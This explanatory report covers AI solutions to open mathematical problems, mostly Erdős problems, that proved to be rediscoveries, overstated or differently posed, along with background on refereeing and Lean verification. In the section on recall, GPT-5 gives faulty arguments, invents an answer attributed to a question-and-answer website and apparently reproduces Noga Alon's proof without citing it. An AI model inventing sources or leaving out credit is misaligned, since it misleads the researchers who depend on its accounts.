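# AI solutions to open mathematical problems that were later withdrawn, corrected or found already known

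## How a mathematical result is announced, checked and corrected

Between 2024 and 2026, AI companies and individual users of AI systems announced solutions to many open mathematical problems. A good number of the solutions were correct and new. Others contained errors, repeated theorems that had already been published, or answered a slightly different question from the one in the announcement. To understand these cases, readers need some idea of how mathematicians ordinarily decide that a problem is solved, so this report describes that process first.

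An open problem is a question to which nobody is known to have an answer. Many open problems are conjectures, statements that someone expects to be true but cannot prove. A proof is a chain of reasoning from accepted facts to the statement, with no gaps and no cases left out. Checking examples is not enough to prove a conjecture, because it may hold for a billion numbers and fail for the next. A single exception, called a counterexample, disproves the conjecture.

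### Reading, seminars and refereeing

Published proofs leave out steps that their authors consider routine, because a proof with every step written down would be too long for anyone to take in. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024), which draws on 95 interviews, 87 of them with editors of mathematics journals, describes a published proof as an argument that one specialist addresses to others. Some readers find the omitted steps obscure, and those steps can contain serious errors.

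Authors usually post a new paper on a public preprint server, where specialists can read it before any journal has accepted it. They may also present it at seminars, where, according to earlier fieldwork cited by Greiffenhagen (2023), most of the audience follows the overall argument and has little interest in all its details. If anyone checks the paper in detail, it is a referee, an anonymous specialist whom a journal asks to report on it. Greiffenhagen found that editors at the most prestigious journals first ask senior mathematicians for a quick opinion on whether the result matters, and only then send the paper out for checking.

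Referees verify less of a paper than an outsider might expect. Editors usually ask for only one report, since a second would duplicate a great deal of work. The mathematicians Greiffenhagen interviewed estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, though some had spent fifty hours or more on one. Many said they look for the few places where the argument could fail, work through those closely, and skip steps they recognize as standard, rather than reading line by line. One interviewee said that for some papers, perhaps five people in the world could follow all the details.

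In an older survey, *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) sent a questionnaire to 27 journal editors and got 13 replies. Of the eleven editors who said how much a referee should check, six wanted every proof checked in detail and five wanted only some checked that way. On average, the editors estimated that 52.3% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The sample is tiny and records editors' impressions rather than a count of missed errors, but the results are consistent with the much larger set of interviews.

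Referees can check lightly because the author is held responsible for correctness. Nearly all of Greiffenhagen's interviewees took this view, since the author knows the paper far better than anyone else does. Referees also rely on reputation, and they are more suspicious of papers by newcomers or by experts working in a new field. Neither practice works well for a proof that a language model wrote. Liam Price, who has obtained solutions to Erdős problems from ChatGPT together with the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, does not think he knows enough mathematics to verify them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Barreto helps him find mathematicians who can. In such a case, no author knows the proof as well as editors expect, so the outside reader has to do the author's checking as well.

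Mathematicians published errors long before AI. Greiffenhagen mentions a 1935 compilation of some 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, distinguishes proofs whose flaws mathematicians later repaired, because the plan was sound, from accepted "proofs" that were fundamentally wrong. Most of the editors interviewed thought mistakes were unavoidable but trusted the community to find those in important papers, since other people build on these papers and run into the errors. A minor result that nobody uses gets no such second check, and many of the problems that AI systems have solved are minor.

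### Erdős problems and the word "open"

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, many of them in number theory and in combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements such as networks and sets. He posed them in papers and letters, often with cash prizes ranging from ten dollars to several thousand. In early 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began to collect them for his own use and put the list online at erdosproblems.com. In August 2025 he added a comment section, which gave every problem a public page where anyone could post a solution or object to one. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counts 1,221 problems in the site's database on October 17, 2026, of which 576 were resolved and 645 were open or unresolved.

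"Open" on this site means that Bloom is not aware of a published solution. The page of each open problem has a notice asking readers to search the literature before they put much effort into it. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) describe "open" more roughly as meaning that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find it. In a discussion archived by the Lean community (2026), Bloom said that whether a problem counts as "solved" is partly a matter of taste, for example when someone has proved a statement for all large numbers and only a finite computation remains.

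Solutions to Erdős problems get overlooked for ordinary reasons. Erdős wrote more than a thousand papers, and until Bloom's site nobody had gathered the problems in one place. Problem 339, about which numbers are sums of distinct members of a given set, comes from a 100-page paper that lists many other problems and has been cited by roughly 700 later works, any of which might hold the answer. Other solutions can't be found by following citations. Bubeck and colleagues explain that a later paper settles Problem 515, about integrals along a path for a certain kind of complex function, by proving something more general in a different vocabulary, and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The mathematician Christian Pommerenke answered Problem 1043 in a brief side comment between two theorems. The published review of his paper overlooked the comment, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier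 article in German. The answer to Problem 1089 is an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. According to Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, the 1981 authors seem not to have noticed that they had resolved an Erdős problem.

Solutions to the lesser Erdős problems are often obscure. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* points out that they are rarely worth a journal article and rarely cited afterwards. The mathematician Terence Tao, who maintains a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, warns that the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that many of the easier ones never received serious study. According to his caveats, as reported in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, a problem that was open for fifty years before an AI system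 solved it may have received little effort, or perhaps none.

All this makes it hard to establish that a result is new. Feng and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind or at universities, ran an AI system on 700 problems listed as open and then had mathematicians examine its answers. The most laborious step was finding out whether a solution had already been published and whether the AI's answer addressed the problem Erdős had meant. This took more work than checking whether the answers were correct.

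### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system can write definitions, a theorem and its proof so that a computer can check the proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Lean's core as a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks the proof mechanically. Lean breaks the proof down into elementary steps, and the kernel tests whether each follows by a fixed logical rule from the axioms or from something already proved. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof. The kernel checks the last line of a million-line proof as strictly as the first, which no human referee can do.

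The check needs further precautions when the claimant might cheat, even by accident. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe the precautions they used in August 2026, when they tested AI systems on 68 conjectures from Bloom's list. A program called Comparator holds a trusted copy of the conjecture and accepts a submission only if it proves the identical statement, with every underlying definition unchanged. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out "sorry", the placeholder for a step still to be proved. Comparator then runs the whole submission through the kernel again. One still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment in which they run.

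The kernel therefore gives a strong guarantee that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement expresses the intended problem. In Lean, for instance, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this convention can write a theorem that looks right but means something else. For that reason, Bloom himself read every statement in the benchmark that software had translated into Lean. Feng and colleagues report that many of the English statements in the database are also flawed if taken literally, so an expert must still judge whether a formally verified proof answers the intended question.

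A Lean check also does not establish that a result is original, because the kernel does not compare the proof with the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom remark that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones. They write that mathematicians had not yet properly "digested" five solutions that Lean had already verified. Lean's shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, also lacks many standard results from the research literature, and anyone who wants to use a missing result must first prove it in Lean. Many AI proofs are therefore written in ordinary prose, and the older methods of checking still apply to them.

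### Kinds of failure, and how to date a correction

An announced solution can fail in four ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of failure | What is wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery | The solution is correct, but someone had already solved the problem | A model proves that an equation has no whole-number solutions, and a reader finds the theorem in a journal from 1962 |
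| Overstated originality | The result is new, but less of it is new than the announcement implied | A company advertises a new method, and the central idea turns out to come from a 2019 paper that the announcement does not credit |
| Statement mismatch | The proof is valid but proves a different statement from the announced one | A problem asks for three numbers with a certain property, the posted wording forgets to exclude zero, and the model answers 0, 0, 0 |
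| Flawed proof | A step does not follow, so the conclusion is not established | A model divides both sides of an inequality by a quantity that may be negative |

A result counts as a rediscovery whether or not the earlier solution was in the model's training data, which is often impossible to determine. A flawed proof leaves the problem open. The statement may still be true, and the claimant may be able to repair the argument. A withdrawal is the claimant's public announcement that a proof no longer stands, and it does not imply that the statement is false.

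These failures require different checks. Lean can expose a flawed proof, but it can't detect a rediscovery or an exaggerated claim of originality. Those take someone who knows the literature or can search it well. Lean helps against a statement mismatch only once a person has confirmed that the formal statement is the right one. An announcement can therefore include a logically sound proof, certified by Lean, and still need correcting.

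Two measures make the cases comparable. The finder is the person, group or program that first identified the fault. The time to correction runs from the public announcement of the result to the first public identification of the fault. Suppose a company announces a proof on March 1. A specialist e-mails the company about an error on March 4, another reader posts the same error on a forum on March 9, and the company withdraws the proof on March 12. The specialist is the finder, and the time to correction is eight days, counted to the forum post rather than to the e-mail or the withdrawal. If private messages never become public, outsiders may credit the wrong finder and think detection was slower than it was. A fault that nobody has found yet has no time to correction, so an average over known cases leaves out undetected faults.

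### From contest problems to research problems

In 2024 the most prominent claims about AI and mathematics concerned contests. That July, Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 performed at silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition for school students, with proofs in Lean. A year later, as Liu recounts, an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Former medalists graded OpenAI's answers, while Google DeepMind's result was officially certified.

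There are few documented cases from 2024 of someone overclaiming an AI solution to an open problem. This must be partly because contest problems come with known solutions and experienced graders, so a bad proof is rarely announced.

Research problems have no known answers against which to check a proposed solution. Claims of AI solutions multiplied from the autumn of 2025 and soon extended well beyond minor Erdős problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. Liu reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude, and released it as a Lean formalization of about 17 million lines. The well-documented corrections begin with a much more modest claim, OpenAI's October 2025 announcement about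 GPT-5 and ten problems on Bloom's list.

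## AI solutions to Erdős problems that were already in print

On October 11, 2025, Sebastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved an Erdős problem "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". His description was accurate. Bloom's site listed the problem, number 339, as open, and GPT-5 had found the paper that answers it. Within a week, OpenAI staff described ten such problems in words that led many readers to think GPT-5 had proved ten new theorems.

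### From "listed as open" to "previously unsolved"

The success with Problem 339 led the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke to ask GPT-5 about every problem listed as open. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke's post credited GPT-5 with identifying ten problems "listed as open" and making substantial headway on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and that all had been open for decades.

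Sellke's phrase accurately described a website, but Weil's was a claim about mathematics and was false for all ten problems. The slip was easy to make because "found" can mean either "worked out" or "looked up". The remark about decades was also inaccurate. Pommerenke answered Problem 1043 in 1961, three years after Erdős published it. Problem 515 did stay open for about two decades after Erdős posed it in 1961, but a paper published in 1984 settled it.

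Bloom replied on X that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He said that GPT-5 had found references he did not know about, and that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution. Nusca (2025) quotes the reply in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* and reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the claim embarrassing, that the original post disappeared, and that OpenAI employees who had spread it apologized.

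Accounts differ on whether the posts went up on October 17 or October 18. Marcus writes in *Erdosgate* that Bubeck posted his own version of the larger claim on Friday, October 17, that the first objections came within hours, and that the post was deleted the next day. By that chronology, the claim was corrected in less than a day. Bloom found the error. About 100,000 people viewed Bubeck's post.

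Bubeck later wrote that his posts had created unnecessary confusion. He said he had been excited by how much GPT-5 could help researchers navigate existing knowledge, and that his October 11 remark about Problem 339 had been tongue-in-cheek. Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, did not believe him. The Decoder pointed out that Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still chose the ambiguous phrase "found solutions". The October 11 post supports the claim that he knew, but it doesn't show whether he meant to mislead anyone.

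Bloom could correct the claim without any mathematics because he knew what a word on his own site meant. The speed of his correction is therefore poor evidence of how quickly experts find a mistake in a proof.

The modest wording returned in the November 2025 paper by Bubeck and colleagues. In their section of the paper, Sawhney and Sellke describe the work as "locating previously published solutions to 10 problems". They list partial progress on ten further problems, one fewer than in the posts, and count only the second of Problem 883's two parts as solved.

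### How GPT-5 found the old papers

Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 a link to each problem's page, or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress, even though the site listed the problem as open. They ran many of these queries in parallel with OpenAI's internal tools and used GPT-5 to filter the answers. For Problem 339, the first query succeeded with just a screenshot. They report that the references were generally accurate and easy to check by hand. They found no invented references, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress.

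These results would have been hard to find with an ordinary web search, because Bloom's numbering is recent and searching for "Problem 515" would not turn up a 1984 paper. GPT-5 had to recognize that a theorem in an old paper covers the question, and somebody then had to confirm this. The theorem that answers Problem 515 applies only if its authors' definitions allow a certain function to become infinite at some points. GPT-5 pointed to the passages showing that they do, and later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27. For Problem 1043, it translated and explained Pommerenke's German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could verify them.

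For Problem 750, the search also included a small piece of proof. The problem concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The version that Sawhney and Sellke discuss asks for a graph whose points cannot be colored with finitely many colors so that joined points always differ. Any m of its points must also include at least (1/2 − ε)m with no lines between them, where ε is a small number fixed in advance. A 1982 paper that GPT-5 found proves instead that any m of the points include at least (1 − ε)m that split into two groups, with no lines inside either group. The larger group contains at least half of those points, or (1/2 − ε/2)m, which is slightly more than the problem requires. This easy step was not in the paper, and Sawhney and Sellke believe that GPT-5 supplied it.

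Finding old solutions was already routine on the site. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved", some because a reader had found an answer that was years old. Mathematicians lose time when nobody finds these answers. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent a while on Problem 490 and recommended it to other students before he found that a 1976 paper, "On a problem of P. Erdős", had solved it. In October 2025, Bloom praised GPT-5's ability to search the literature in the same exchange in which he corrected Weil.

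### Problems 333, 397 and 281

GPT-5 wrote no new proofs for those ten problems, apart from small deductions like those just described. By December 2025, people were posting proofs that a model had written itself, but someone had already solved three of the four problems in this table.

| Problem | Claimant and model | Earlier work | Finder | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, GPT-5.2 | A 1977 paper by Erdős | An unnamed user of Bloom's site | A few hours |
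| 397 | Claimant not named by Liu; GPT-5.2 Pro | A Chinese selection test from 2012 | Not named by Liu | Unknown |
| 281 | Neel Somani, GPT-5.2 Pro | Theorems printed in 1936 and 1966 | KoishiChan, a forum participant | Short, but without an exact figure |
| 728 | Barreto and Price, GPT-5.2 Pro | No earlier solution found | None | None |

Barreto posted the proof for Problem 333, which deals with sums of sets of integers, early on Christmas morning. He wrote that, as far as he and Price knew, this was the first time a language model had, on its own, resolved an Erdős problem that humans had not already resolved. A few hours later, Quanta Magazine reports, another user pointed out that Erdős had answered the question himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto acknowledged the mistake, said it was the second time he had made it, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

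For these problems, Price settled on asking a chatbot for a solution, giving the answer to a fresh chatbot to check, and repeating this until the proof looks workable. This method can expose a bad argument, but it has no step that would catch a sound proof of a result already in print. Barreto told Quanta that GPT-5.2 made little headway when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to present the problem as easier than it was. Such a prompt does little to steer the model toward earlier papers.

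Liu lists Problem 397 among the problems for which GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs around January 2026, which Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, then translated into Lean. The same problem had been set for school students, with a known answer, more than thirteen years earlier, as Problem 3 on the first day of the 2012 test that China used to select its International Mathematical Olympiad team. A careful search of research journals could easily have missed this exam.

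The third case is Problem 281, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980. Its earlier solution was in two pieces. The problem starts from a list of whole numbers, called moduli. For each modulus, one picks a remainder and crosses out every whole number that leaves that remainder when divided by the modulus. With the moduli 2 and 4, for example, one might pick the remainders 1 and 0, which crosses out the odd numbers and the multiples of 4. This leaves 2, 6, 10 and so on, a quarter of all whole numbers.

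Suppose an infinite list of moduli has the property that, whichever remainders one picks, the proportion of whole numbers that survive is zero. Erdős and Graham asked whether, for any small ε > 0, there must be some k such that the first k moduli leave a proportion below ε for every choice of remainders. The difficulty is that the same k has to work for every choice.

Somani gave the problem to GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026 and got a proof that uses ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, Tao called the result "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI system solving an open mathematical problem. Shortly afterwards, a user of the site's forum, KoishiChan, noticed that two old theorems together solve the problem.

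One is the mathematician C. A. Rogers's theorem that, for a finite list of moduli, the proportion of survivors is largest when every chosen remainder is 0. With 2 and 4, choosing 0 both times leaves the odd numbers, half of the total, and no other choice leaves more. So it is enough to study the case where all the remainders are 0, which means crossing out the multiples of each modulus. A 1936 theorem of Harold Davenport and Erdős about multiples implies that, if the whole list leaves a proportion of zero, the proportion left by the first k moduli shrinks to zero as k grows. Some k therefore brings it below ε when the remainders are all 0, and by Rogers's theorem the same k works for every other choice.

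Erdős had thus co-written half of the answer 44 years before he helped pose the question. He seems either not to have known the other half or to have forgotten it. Rogers never published his theorem. It appears in print only on three pages of a 1966 book by Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth, who say in a footnote that Rogers had communicated it to them. Tao found just three later works that cite the theorem and could not find it online. In one of the three, a celebrated 2007 paper that solves another Erdős problem, five specialists mention the theorem only because their colleague Gérald Tenenbaum had told them about it. Tenenbaum suspected that someone had altered the wording of Problem 281, but Tao thought it more likely that a good theorem had never become widely known.

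Problem 281 was posed after the 1936 paper and the 1966 book were published, so KoishiChan could not find the solution by searching them for the problem. A reader had to know or find a general fact about remainders and see that it reduced the problem to a solved one. It is debatable whether a problem counts as "already solved" when nobody had combined the two results. The maintainers of Tao's public record took the strict view that it does, and moved the entry from the solutions without known precedent to those with one.

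### Problem 728, where the search found no precedent

Barreto and Price had more success with Problem 728, a question about divisibility. They had a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro by January 4, 2026, ten days after the disappointment over Problem 333. Barreto used Aristotle to certify the proof, and Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer active on the forum, had ChatGPT write up the formalized result. This time nobody could find an earlier solution.

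Tao announced the result on Mastodon as a milestone, with qualifications. He said the AI system had worked more or less autonomously after some feedback on a first attempt, and had solved the problem "in the spirit" in which the site's community had reconstructed it. To the best of his knowledge, nobody had published the result before, although searchers had found similar results with similar proofs. He added that in most previous cases a solution had later turned up in the literature.

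The number theorist Carl Pomerance soon released a short note showing that the methods of one of his earlier papers also solve Problem 728. Tao still considered the AI solution the first to explicitly address the problem. He thought this was partly because the original wording was so poor that it allowed unwanted trivial solutions.

Problems 281 and 728 are more alike than their labels suggest. An expert with the right book or paper could have proved either result fairly quickly, but nobody had written down either proof as an answer to Erdős. One difference is that existing theorems immediately imply the answer to Problem 281, while Pomerance had to rerun his method to get the answer to Problem 728. Mathematicians accept such distinctions, but a company or newspaper that wants to know whether an AI system solved an open problem will get an answer that depends on what someone counted as already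 known.

### Why an empty search does not prove that a result is new

A searcher can show that a result is old by finding one earlier proof, but to show that it is new, they would have to check every book, journal, thesis and exam paper in every language, including those that prove a more general result without mentioning the problem.

The October 2025 search gives a rough idea of how much such a search misses. Sawhney and Sellke asked GPT-5 about every problem then listed as open. These presumably included problems 281, 333 and 397, since the site still listed all three as open when claimants put them to GPT-5.2 two or three months later. Sawhney and Sellke report earlier solutions to ten problems and partial progress on ten more, but none of the three is among them. GPT-5 apparently missed an answer by Erdős himself that had been in print since 1977, although it found a side remark by Pommerenke.

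After October, Bloom, Tao and others began to note on the problem pages when GPT-5 and other models had searched for an existing solution and found none, as with Problem 689 and Problem 990, for instance. Bubeck and colleagues call such a note a "soft certificate" that the solution is unlikely to be in the published literature.

A solution may already be in print even if a search finds no precedent. Suppose, for illustration, that half of 100 AI solutions have a precedent, and that a search finds an existing precedent four times out of five. The search identifies 40 of the 50 old results, leaving 60 that look new. Ten of those 60 are old, or one in six, compared with one in two before the search. A second search with a similar model would help less than the first, because it would probably miss many of the same sources. No online search would find a text that is not online, as with Rogers's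 theorem.

Better tools reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe PriorProof, which tests whether the techniques in a proof already occur in a dated collection of formal proofs. They also describe Matlas and TheoremSearch, which search for published theorems. They warn that a technique's absence from a collection does not prove that the technique is new. The reliability of the search tools depends on how much of the literature they cover, how accurately software has extracted the theorems, and whether they can match equivalent statements that are worded differently.

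### The counts on Tao's wiki

Tao set up a wiki that sorts AI contributions to the Erdős problems by how much humans did and by what the literature already contained. Jiang and colleagues counted its entries on September 4, 2026. By then the page carried a notice that updates had stopped and that its latest data were from June 30.

The wiki lists 57 problems on which an AI system worked without significant human involvement and for which nobody had identified comparable literature. It lists another 24 on which an AI system also worked without significant human involvement, but for which someone later identified comparable literature. These 24 are 29.6% of the combined 81. On a further 37 problems, the AI system built on literature already known from the start. The largest groups are formalization (184 problems), collaboration between humans and AI (116), and literature search (77).

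Three in ten is a rough figure. The wiki lists some problems in more than one category, and its entries include partial, incorrect and unverified results as well as complete solutions. "Comparable" literature may not contain the full answer, and deciding what is comparable takes judgment, as with Problems 281 and 728. The figure also covers only the attempts that someone chose to record.

The number of precedents is more likely to grow than to shrink. A problem moves from the group of 57 to the group of 24 when someone finds an old paper, and it moves back only if that paper turns out not to apply. If ten of the 57 moved, the share would be 34 out of 81, or 42%. By June 30, people had had only a few weeks or months to search for precedents for the solutions posted in the spring of 2026. Jiang and colleagues cite five seemingly new solutions from the Gemini study of 700 problems, while Quanta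 Magazine cites four. The difference may reflect a move of this kind, though the two may have counted differently.

In January Tao wrote that most AI solutions had turned out to have a precedent, and by the end of June the recorded share was about 30%. The counts cannot show whether this apparent fall reflects more new results or less searching. The models had improved and may have been solving problems that nobody had solved before. Claimants who knew what had happened to Barreto may also have searched before they posted, so that fewer old results reached the "AI alone" categories. Or fewer people may have been looking for precedents. Searches like KoishiChan's are unpaid, the number of solutions to search for had grown, and Tao has since stepped away from the Erdős problem community.

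The page stopped at June 30, so it also leaves out the summer and autumn of 2026, when AI systems produced many of their most important results. If someone now finds a precedent for one of the 57 problems, the wiki's totals will not change. Anyone who wants a current share would have to check the problem pages one by one.

### Recall or independent derivation

A model can arrive at an old result by recalling the earlier proof from its training data or by deriving a proof itself. Reading the proof online during the session counts here as recall. The result is a rediscovery either way, but only derivation is evidence that the model could solve a problem that nobody has solved. If the model recalled the proof, it also left out a citation it should have included.

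The best-documented case that points to recall is a question about codes, not an Erdős problem. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, had wondered about it for years, and their account appears in the paper by Bubeck and colleagues. A code here is a collection of strings of zeros and ones that pass certain parity checks, each of which requires the number of ones in some set of positions to be even. Each position stands for a pair of points chosen from n, and the code must exclude every string whose ones mark exactly the pairs within some group of two or more points. Guruswami and Gopalan wanted to know the smallest number of checks that achieves this.

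Choosing the checks at random shows that about n of them are enough. GPT-5 at first gave a series of faulty arguments that about n are also necessary, including an invented answer attributed to a question-and-answer website. When Guruswami and Gopalan challenged it, GPT-5 produced an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. They then found, without GPT-5, a construction that uses exactly that many. They were delighted, but later learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had posted the same answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's half of the proof was identical to his. When they later put the question to GPT-5 Pro in a fresh session, it gave the answer and cited Alon's paper, including the theorem number.

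Guruswami and Gopalan concluded that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's proof without recognizing its source. The identical argument and the later citation make that plausible. But in other attempts GPT-5 set the problem up in the right way and then derived only weaker bounds, which looks more like searching for a proof than recalling one. The argument also rests on a classical theorem, and two people who both thought of applying it might well write the same few lines. Matching proofs are strong evidence of recall when they are long or share an odd choice, such as an unnecessary constant or a mistake, but weaker evidence when they are short and use a standard tool.

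By contrast, the evidence on Problem 281 suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro derived its proof rather than recalling it. Tao judged the proof "rather different" from earlier ones, though they may still have influenced it. The proof that KoishiChan pieced together uses Rogers's theorem, which is hard to find outside one 1966 book. If GPT-5.2 Pro had recalled that proof, its answer would probably have included some version of the theorem, but it used ergodic theory instead. The model may have adapted an ergodic argument it had seen for a similar problem, but human mathematicians do that constantly, and people would ordinarily call it derivation.

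There is less evidence for the other two problems, because neither Quanta's account of Problem 333 nor Liu's account of Problem 397 compares the model's proof with the older one. Solutions to selection tests circulate widely among students who train for olympiads and are likely to be in a model's training data, so GPT-5.2 Pro may have recalled its proof of Problem 397. But it could probably have solved the problem without having seen a solution, since a gifted teenager can solve it in an afternoon.

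More could be done to tell whether a model recalled a proof or derived it. A full record of the session would show whether the model had searched the web and what it had read. The company that trained the model could search the training data for the older paper. Finding it would show that recall was possible, though not that it had happened. Not finding it would settle little, because a search for the paper's wording can miss a translation or a paraphrase. It is easy to ask the model in a fresh session whether it knows the result, as Guruswami and Gopalan did, but their first session shows that a model may fail to name a source that it can name on another day. Researchers could also alter the problem so that the old proof no longer works but the difficulty stays about the same. A model that had derived its first proof should often solve the new version, and should do much better than one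 that had only recalled it.

The cleanest way to rule out recall is to test a model on a theorem that someone has proved but not yet made public. The statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy used such a theorem for a different purpose in August 2025, when he asked GPT-5 which known results were related to a new theorem of his group. He reran the queries in a new, temporary session so that GPT-5 could not draw on earlier conversations. This method cannot be used for a paper from 1977, because it was published before any language model was built.

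A high share of rediscoveries would not show that models mostly recall earlier proofs, because the problems that AI systems have solved are a selected group. A database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, which The Decoder cites, put the success rate of AI attempts on Erdős problems in early 2026 at one to two percent. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the solved problems were obscure and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. If a problem is easy enough that a model has a good chance of solving it unaided, some mathematician may also have solved it in passing decades ago. Rediscoveries would therefore be common even among models that had never seen the earlier proofs.

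The same reasoning suggests that an earlier solution is least likely to have been overlooked when the problem is well known. Adamczewski and Bloom name the AI solutions to Problems 90, 146 and 183 as exceptions to their description of obscure problems and routine methods. Problem 90 is the unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had known since 1946 and generally believed to be true. Specialists would almost certainly have noticed if anyone had published a counterexample.

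## Correct results that were less original than announced

Critics who call a correct AI result unoriginal may mean that somebody had already proved it, which they can show only by producing an earlier theorem at least as strong. They may instead mean that somebody had already published its main ideas, even if the theorem itself is new. An earlier paper containing the decisive step is enough to show this. Or they may mean that the claimant failed to credit the people whose work the proof used, which they must show by comparing what the proof uses with what the claimant cites. This last charge can hold even if the model worked everything out for itself, because mathematicians expect an author who reinvents a published step to cite it.

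### GPT-5 Pro and the step size of gradient descent

In August 2025, two months before the dispute over Bloom's list, Bubeck announced on X that GPT-5 Pro could prove new and interesting mathematics. His example came from *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, which Guy Barzilai and Ohad Shamir had posted that March. The paper concerns gradient descent, the standard way to minimize a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The length of each step is the slope at the current point times a fixed number η, called the step size.

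Barzilai and Shamir studied when gradient descent on a convex (bowl-shaped) function is guaranteed never to lower the function by more in one step than in the step before. The answer depends on the step size η and on L, the fastest rate at which the function's slope can change. In the first version of their paper, they proved the guarantee for η up to 1/L, showed that it can fail above 1.75/L, and left the range in between open. Given that version, GPT-5 Pro proved the guarantee up to 1.5/L. But Barzilai and Shamir, with Moslem Zamani as an additional author, had already posted a revised version proving it up to 1.75/L.

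No one can raise that last bound, as an example with L = 1 shows. The function equals x²/2 up to x = 0.6 and continues from there as a straight line with slope 0.6. From x = −1, with a step size of 1.8, just over the limit, the first step leads to x = 0.8 and lowers the function from 0.50 to 0.30, a drop of 0.20. The second step leads to x = −0.28 and lowers it to about 0.04, a larger drop of 0.26. With a step size of 1.5, the drops are 0.375 and 0.094, so the second is smaller, as expected.

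Bubeck mentioned the revised paper in the same thread, so the correction was almost immediate, although anyone who read only his first post would have missed it. He argued that GPT-5 Pro had not copied the revision, because its bound was weaker and its proof extended the argument of the first version. That is good evidence that the model derived its proof, but the theorem was not new, since the revised paper's proof for every step size up to 1.75/L includes every step size up to 1.5/L. GPT-5 Pro had contributed a different proof of a weaker statement. Ernest Ryu, a specialist in optimization, thought an experienced doctoral student could have worked it out in a few hours.

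### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

The dispute over AlphaEvolve was about what counts as the same result. Google DeepMind announced the system in May 2025. It uses Gemini models to rewrite computer programs repeatedly, and an automatic scorer selects the best ones. One of its discoveries was a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. Google DeepMind presented this as the first improvement in 56 years on Volker Strassen's method "in this setting".

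The textbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries of the answer. In 1969 Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method to multiply the matrices block by block, and again for each product of two blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

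Critics soon pointed to older schemes that seemed to do as well or better. Shmuel Winograd had published one in 1968 that needs 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, and in 1970 Abraham Waksman got the number down to 46. Winograd's scheme rests on an identity:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The right-hand side has more products, but a₁a₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and b₁b₂ only on a column of the second, so one can compute them once and reuse them. Each of the 16 entries then needs two new multiplications, which makes 32. The four rows and four columns need two each, which adds 16 for a total of 48.

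Multiplying out the bracket gives b₂a₂, where the left-hand side has a₂b₂. These are equal for numbers, including complex numbers, but usually not for matrices. Winograd's and Waksman's schemes therefore fail when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix, so they cannot be applied recursively, as Strassen's method can. AlphaEvolve's scheme keeps the factors in order, so it works on blocks. To multiply two 16×16 matrices, each treated as a 4×4 arrangement of 4×4 blocks, it needs 48 × 48 = 2,304 multiplications, while Strassen's needs 2,401, and the advantage grows with each further level of recursion.

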